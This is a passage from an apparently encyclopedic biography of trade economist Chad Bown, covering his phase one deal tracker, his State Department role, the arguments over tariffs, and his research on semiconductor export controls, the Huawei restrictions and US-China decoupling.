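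Lighthizer had a point about timing. Walters (2020), in *Trump's Trade Czar Details Monitoring of Chinese Compliance With Phase One Deal*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found some merit in his criticism but still found a large gap using his method. Farm exports rose late in the year, from 65 percent of the prorated target in September to 82 percent of the full target in December. Outstanding orders had indicated this rise, which Bown's seasonal adjustment missed. But Lighthizer's forecast was still wrong by 18 percent, and the timing of crop sales could not explain the shortfall in manufactured goods, so Bown was right that China had not kept its promise.

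### Teaching at the State Department

Bown took leave from PIIE to serve as the State Department's chief economist from January 29, 2024, to January 17, 2025. The Office of the Chief Economist provides economic analysis to the department's leaders and diplomats, so he advised them on how trade and industrial policy affected US foreign relations.

Bown told Bucknell Magazine that much of his work was explaining American policy to other governments. He thought many of the Biden administration's policies "made a lot of sense" but that officials had explained the underlying economics poorly. "I felt like my job at the State Department was to teach," he said. He accepted that other countries might still disagree once they understood what the United States was doing. A photograph in the magazine shows him addressing a World Economic Forum meeting in 2024.

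He already knew some of the foreign complaints well. Bown lists a 2023 chapter on Europe's dispute with the United States over electric vehicle subsidies, and a January 2024 article on how Washington had resolved South Korea's objections to the subsidies. His other 2024 publications include a survey of industrial policy and the WTO, and two articles with the legal scholar Kathleen Claussen on a procedure for enforcing workers' rights under the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement.

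Bucknell Magazine describes Bown as nonpartisan, but his State Department job may not fit that description. Both of his posts in the executive branch were under Democratic presidents, and Fortnam (2020) identified him as an "Obama administration economist" in *USTR*, an article on the tracker dispute. Someone whose job is to explain an administration's policy abroad is not a neutral judge of it while in that job. The Biden administration had also kept most of Trump's tariffs on China, and Bown had spent years documenting the costs of those tariffs.

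But his reputation rests mainly on work that others can check. The tracker used public data and a stated method, so anyone who distrusted him could repeat the calculation. He also credited Trump's agreement with stopping the escalation, which a partisan critic might have left out. His opinions about policy, including his view that Biden's policy made sense, deserve more caution because readers can't verify them in the same way.

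### The argument over tariffs

Bown returned to PIIE in January 2025. His book with Keynes, *How to Win a Trade War*, came out in 2026. Keynes, by then a columnist at the Financial Times, is its first author. The title is ironic. Bown told Bucknell Magazine that they both believe "nobody wins from a trade war." They wrote the book to explain to general readers how the conflict came about, and wanted it to be fun to read.

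His own case against the tariffs begins with early studies of the 2018 tariffs, which he cites in his 2021 article. They consistently contradicted Trump's claim that China bore the cost. The tariffs also fell heavily on American manufacturers. By early 2020, more than 80 percent of the intermediate inputs (parts and materials used to make other goods) that the United States bought from China faced new tariffs of 25 percent. Retaliation then hurt exporters, and in the car industry the damage outlasted the tariffs.

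Lighthizer made the opposing case at the 2020 hearing. He argued that China was a serious problem and that earlier administrations had done nothing effective about it. He said tariffs had produced a written agreement that covered intellectual property and technology transfer as well as purchases, and that the United States could enforce it without facing retaliation. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Ambassador Robert E. Lighthizer* (Lighthizer, 2020), he added that the benefits of the president's policies were "unmistakable" before the pandemic, and pointed to wage growth. He also expected tariffs to reduce the trade deficit with China and encourage companies to produce essential goods at home.

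The last point is the hardest for a free trader to dismiss, because a country may want to make its own medical equipment even if imports are cheaper. Senator Maria Cantwell asked Lighthizer why the United States did not drop its remaining tariffs on protective equipment during the pandemic. He answered that a 7 percent tariff on masks had no real impact and should stay as an incentive for American producers. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, since a tariff too small to matter to buyers gives producers little protection.

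Bown also concluded from the early pandemic that officials knew little about how Americans used the goods they were taxing. On March 5, 2020, Lighthizer's office refused to exempt a part that the maker of Purell needed for its hand sanitizer dispensers. It reversed the decision only in April, after the press reported it. General Motors had to ask for tariff relief on parts for the ventilators that the administration had ordered it to build. These cases suggest that governments may struggle to choose the right products for national security tariffs, though they don't rule out such tariffs.

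Bown agreed with part of the complaint about the trade deficit. He told The Diplomat that China's overall trade surplus had at times been too large and had harmed the world economy. But he thought a deal between two countries would mostly move the problem elsewhere. When China bought more American coal, for example, it bought less from Australia. Such shifts also made it harder for Washington to persuade its allies to act together against Chinese subsidies. The two men were closer on whether tariffs gave the United States leverage than their exchange over the tracker suggests. Bown, too, valued parts of the agreement, but he doubted that they were worth the cost.

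Since his return, Bown has written about the renewed conflict. In an article due to appear in the Asian Economic Policy Review, he examines how the 2025 tariffs affected the separation of American and Chinese supply chains. In *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war* (Journal of World Trade, 2026), he discusses a possible settlement over technology and critical minerals.

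## How he came to study semiconductor trade

Semiconductors, or chips, were among the first Chinese goods that the United States hit with 25 percent tariffs in July 2018, so Bown's record of the trade war covered them from the start. Bown lists a short article from that year, *Trump, China, and Tariffs: From Soybeans to Semiconductors*, written with two co-authors. His first journal article on export controls followed in the spring of 2020. In December 2020 he published a history of the chip trade, *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020).

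Bown explains some of the links between these steps. He writes that the December paper stems from a keynote he gave that year at a forum of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Its section on export controls borrows heavily from an article he published in September, and its figures on China's chip purchases come from his phase one tracker. The earlier step, from tariffs to export controls, is inferred from the dates and the spring article, which treats the controls as a further stage of the same trade war.

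### Export controls and the problem of trust

The spring article, *Export Controls* (Bown, 2020), appeared in a Duke University law journal. It begins with the Trump administration's confusing signals on export controls in early 2020. On January 6, the administration announced that companies would need a license to export certain artificial intelligence (AI) software for satellite imagery. In February, newspapers reported that it might also block sales of jet engines to China and stop foreign chipmakers from using American equipment to make chips for Chinese customers. Trump then tweeted that the country was open for business and dismissed the "always used National Security excuse." By late March, officials were working on the chip rule again.

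The AI control was narrow, but Bown worried that broader ones might follow. Banks, retailers and carmakers already used AI, and broad controls could push companies to move their research and production abroad. Uncertainty about the rules could also delay investment.

He nevertheless accepted that export controls can be the best available policy. If a product does harm only when it reaches a foreign adversary, limiting exports addresses that harm directly. If the harm is large enough, a complete ban may be the right policy.

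A government may want to restrict exports even when there is no threat. Bown's example is chipmaking equipment. If the United States is a large supplier and sells less of it abroad, the price falls at home and rises elsewhere. American chipmakers benefit, while foreign ones pay more, including Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. American equipment makers lose more than American chipmakers gain, and a ban raises no tax revenue to make up the difference. But a government that cares more about its chipmakers might impose one anyway.

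Learning by doing strengthens the temptation. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, whose study of memory chips Bown cites in the December paper, found that the cost of making a chip fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. In other words,

unit cost after n doublings = starting unit cost × 0.8ⁿ

Three doublings cut the cost almost in half. A restriction that shifts production from TSMC to American firms therefore gives them a cost advantage as well as extra sales.

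Allies can't easily tell a real security threat from a pretext, because the evidence may be secret. Bown thought Trump's 2018 steel tariffs had made them more suspicious, since Trump justified the tariffs on national security grounds even though most of the steel came from friendly countries. If every government responds with its own restrictions, they all end up worse off. WTO rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for national security, and Bown saw no good way for the WTO to judge such a claim. Rejecting it would look like an attack on a member's sovereignty, but accepting it would invite every government to use the same defense.

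An export control also fails if the buyer can get the product from another country. If General Electric stops selling jet engines to China, Rolls-Royce can sell more. Congress recognized this problem in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and told officials to seek other countries' agreement to new controls. Bown wrote that the government should drop a control that other countries had not adopted within three years. The passage he quotes is weaker, because it lets officials keep the control if they decide that security concerns justify it.

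### How the chip industry changed sides

The December paper compares two trade conflicts. American chip companies demanded government action against Japan in the 1980s but opposed such action in the conflict with China.

Japanese companies rapidly gained share in the American memory chip market in the early 1980s. They had large customers at home and banks that financed them through downturns, and a strong dollar made their chips cheaper. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which Intel and four other companies had founded, filed a petition under Section 301, the law that Trump later used against China. The SIA complained that American firms had little more than 10 percent of the Japanese market and that Japanese firms were dumping chips in the United States and other countries. American companies also filed two antidumping petitions, and the Reagan administration, unusually,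 opened a third case itself.

Japan signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in July 1986 to avoid the duties. Japanese firms agreed to limit their sales to the United States, and their government promised to address dumping in other markets. In a secret side letter, the government also acknowledged that the American industry expected to reach 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. It lifted the tariffs on $135 million of them by the end of the year, as the dumping eased. The other tariffs stayed until 1991, when the American share was close to 20 percent.

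The agreement raised chip prices, which hurt American computer makers and gave some Japanese firms more money for research. It also helped new competitors. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from about 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, though a change in how the United States classified imports makes the comparison imprecise.

The disputes that followed involved trade remedies, Bown's old field. Micron, an American memory company, had licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, and in 1992 it filed an antidumping petition against Samsung and two other South Korean firms. The United States later imposed duties of more than 90 percent on some Taiwanese memory chips. After 2002, South Korean chips faced countervailing duties in the United States, Europe and Japan, and South Korea brought three WTO disputes to get them removed. American companies could also seek protection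 in foreign markets, because their subsidiaries there counted as local producers. In the same years, the US Justice Department was investigating memory makers for keeping prices too high, including some that another part of the government was punishing for low prices. Samsung, Hynix and Infineon pleaded guilty and paid a total of $645 million in fines.

By 2018, companies like Qualcomm and Nvidia designed chips but paid firms like TSMC to make them, while other companies supplied the design software and equipment. Six of the ten largest chip companies in 2020 were American, but the United States had less than 15 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity. More than a third of the American industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China.

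The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the 2018 tariffs, although it shared the government's concerns about Chinese subsidies and technology theft. China did not retaliate against integrated circuits or chipmaking equipment because it needed both. Under the phase one agreement, its purchases of chips and equipment through October 2020 were higher relative to their targets than its purchases of other goods. Bown thought China was stockpiling before further export controls rather than complying with the agreement. He also pointed out that American policy was contradictory, because the administration was asking China to buy more chips while limiting sales to the companies most likely to buy them.

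### Cutting off Huawei

Huawei is a Chinese maker of smartphones and telecommunications equipment. In 2019 its revenue was about as large as Microsoft's, and it had 27.5 percent of the world market for 5G base stations. Bown described concerns that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over data that passed through its equipment, and that independent hackers could exploit weaknesses in the equipment. A British oversight board reported in 2019 that it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could fix its security problems. The United States had no large domestic producer to promote instead. In January 2019 the Justice Department charged Huawei with stealing technology and helping Iran avoid sanctions. Huawei denied the charges, but the indictment gave the government a legal basis for export controls.

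In May and August 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a license. This restricted sales of American-made chips to Huawei, and of design software to its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. But Huawei could still buy chips made in foreign factories, such as Samsung's in South Korea and TSMC's in Taiwan, even when an American company had designed them. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in July 2020 that a 5G network needs more than 50 important kinds of chip, and that only three of them might be hard to find outside the United States. The association's members wanted to keep selling to Huawei, so it had a motive to call the controls ineffective. But the government had evidently reached a similar conclusion, because it had already begun to extend them.

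From May 2020 the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC and Samsung had to choose between selling to Huawei and using American software and equipment. The table shows why this was a stronger threat.

| Market | American share |
|---|---|
| China's chip imports | 5% |
| Chip design software, worldwide | About 85% (three companies) |
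| Chipmaking equipment, worldwide | More than 40% (three companies) |

The 5 percent figure understates China's reliance on American companies, because trade statistics count a chip that Qualcomm designs and TSMC makes as Taiwanese. But those were the chips the 2019 rule had failed to cover.

In November 2020 Huawei announced that it was selling part of its smartphone business. Bown took this as a sign that the controls had had some effect. The next month the administration added SMIC, a major Chinese contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.

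### What the controls cost, and the case for them

Bown thought the controls might be too broad. Chips for Huawei's phones did not endanger anyone's network, so blocking them could cost American companies sales without making the country safer. He acknowledged that blocking them might still make sense if Huawei used profits from phones to cover losses on network equipment.

His larger concern was that foreign chipmakers would replace their American suppliers. The equipment makers' association said that the May 2020 rule had already cost $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. That is very little for this industry, but the association also predicted that customers would start to replace the American technology in their factories. A study commissioned by the SIA estimated that such a shift could cost the American industry tens of billions of dollars a year. Companies would then have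 less money for research, their products would fall behind, and they would lose more customers. This was a bad-case scenario from an interested party, and the $17 million in lost sales is little help in judging how likely it was.

In *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Bown called the change in US trade policy one of the biggest causes of the global chip shortage. Chinese buyers had hoarded chips because they feared tighter controls. The 2018 tariffs had also halved American chip imports from China, and imports from other countries had not filled the gap. Bown did not estimate how much of the shortage was due to trade policy, and the other causes he listed were also large: a boom in demand during the pandemic, carmakers that had canceled orders too soon, and a series of natural disasters and accidents.

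The case for the controls is that security can matter more than the lost sales. Bown cites a 2020 State Department paper by Christopher Ford for the government's view of the risks from Huawei. In a note to the spring 2020 article, Bown also set out the likely argument for wider limits on exports to China, which is that foreign technology helps Chinese industry advance and that this advance itself endangers the United States. On this view, a control can be justified even if the product it covers has no direct military use. But Bown's practical objection still applies, because a control does little to slow Chinese industry if other countries sell it the same technology.

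Bown never rejected the security argument. He wrote in the same article that it was not his purpose to judge which technologies threaten the United States. That is reasonable for an economist, but it limits his conclusions. He can show that a control is costly or easy to evade. To show that an effective control costs too much, he would also need some estimate of the harm it prevents.

### Cooperation with allies, then with China

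The December 2020 paper ended mostly with questions. One was whether the United States should have kept China dependent on American chips by selling it all but the most advanced ones while withholding the software and equipment needed to make them.

By July 2021 Bown was recommending that the United States and its partners in Europe and Asia agree on tighter limits for fewer technologies and enforce them on their own companies. He wrote that controls imposed by the United States alone "were bound to flop," though he allowed that the full set of controls might eventually weaken Huawei enough to protect national security. Because companies subject to these joint limits would probably lose Chinese customers, he suggested that the governments jointly fund research. He also supported common standards for 5G equipment, which would let network operators combine products from different suppliers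 and make it harder for any one company to dominate.

He returned to the need for allies in *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023). The article opens on July 1, 1987, when nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Bown had explained the background in 2020. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM, in which every member had a veto. A Japanese company and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, evaded the controls and sold the Soviet Union technology for quieter submarines. Congress wanted to punish Toshiba and Kongsberg, but the Reagan administration feared that harsh penalties would drive allies out of COCOM.

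That history also suggests that cooperation can be hard. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), COCOM's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The controls also strained alliances, although conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. The weaker enforcement supports Bown's preference for a short list, but the strained alliances suggest that allies may struggle to agree even on that.

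In *The Challenge of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023), he considered countries outside the conflict. Trade becomes more expensive for them when they must prove that they are following other governments' controls. Bown suggested subsidized legal help for countries that lack the capacity to do this. His earlier research had looked at a similar problem, the cost of WTO litigation for poor countries.

While he was at the State Department, Bown and Dan Wang of Yale Law School published a survey, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024), that explains why governments subsidize chipmaking. What companies learn in production may benefit other parts of the economy, and many governments hope to create their own Silicon Valley, where firms share workers, suppliers and ideas. But such clustering has concentrated production in a few places, where a drought, an epidemic or a war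 could interrupt supply. Bown and Wang thought the concentration had "arguably gone too far." That gives governments a reason to pay for factories elsewhere, even though each costs about $20 billion.

In the survey, Bown and Wang also write that the most powerful language models need the latest graphics processing units. They name AI, along with weapons and surveillance, as a future use of chips that raises policy issues. Bown had noted in the December 2020 paper that the most advanced logic chips have applications in AI.

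*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of American exports subject to export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. The controls were also a major sticking point in the US–China trade talks of summer 2025, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025). Bown had warned in 2020 about mixing security with trade bargaining, after Trump lifted controls on the Chinese company ZTE during earlier talks.

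In *How export restrictions threaten economic security* (Bown, 2025), he argued that fear of being cut off partly explains why governments have turned to tariffs and subsidies to move supply chains to safer places and keep them there. He proposed that countries working together on economic security should also promise to limit export restrictions against one another. Few governments have made such promises at the WTO, where most commitments concern imports.

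In *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war* (Bown, 2026), Bown suggests that the two rivals negotiate how they reduce their dependence on each other. He writes that American and Chinese restrictions in 2025 caused shortages that nearly forced carmakers worldwide to stop production. Both countries were trying to depend less on each other, but they did not coordinate or communicate their plans. His proposal adapts the GATT's reciprocal bargaining, in which governments exchanged tariff cuts. Each country would agree to reduce its market dominance in key sectors if the other did the same. The two economies would still separate, but at less cost and with less risk of escalation.

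Bown has consistently held that some export controls are justified and that they need other suppliers' support. His view of dependence has changed more. In 2020 he asked whether keeping China dependent on American chips might be the better strategy, but by 2026 he was looking for ways to reduce dependence on both sides. The new proposal is in some tension with his early research, in which the threat of retaliation helped make governments keep their promises. Countries that depend less on each other have less to threaten each other with, so they would need another reason to honor the deal.

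Bown may not expect Trump and Xi to reach a deal. In May 2026 he and Keynes published a New York Times article called "Trump and Xi Would Need Personality Transplants to Get This Deal Done."
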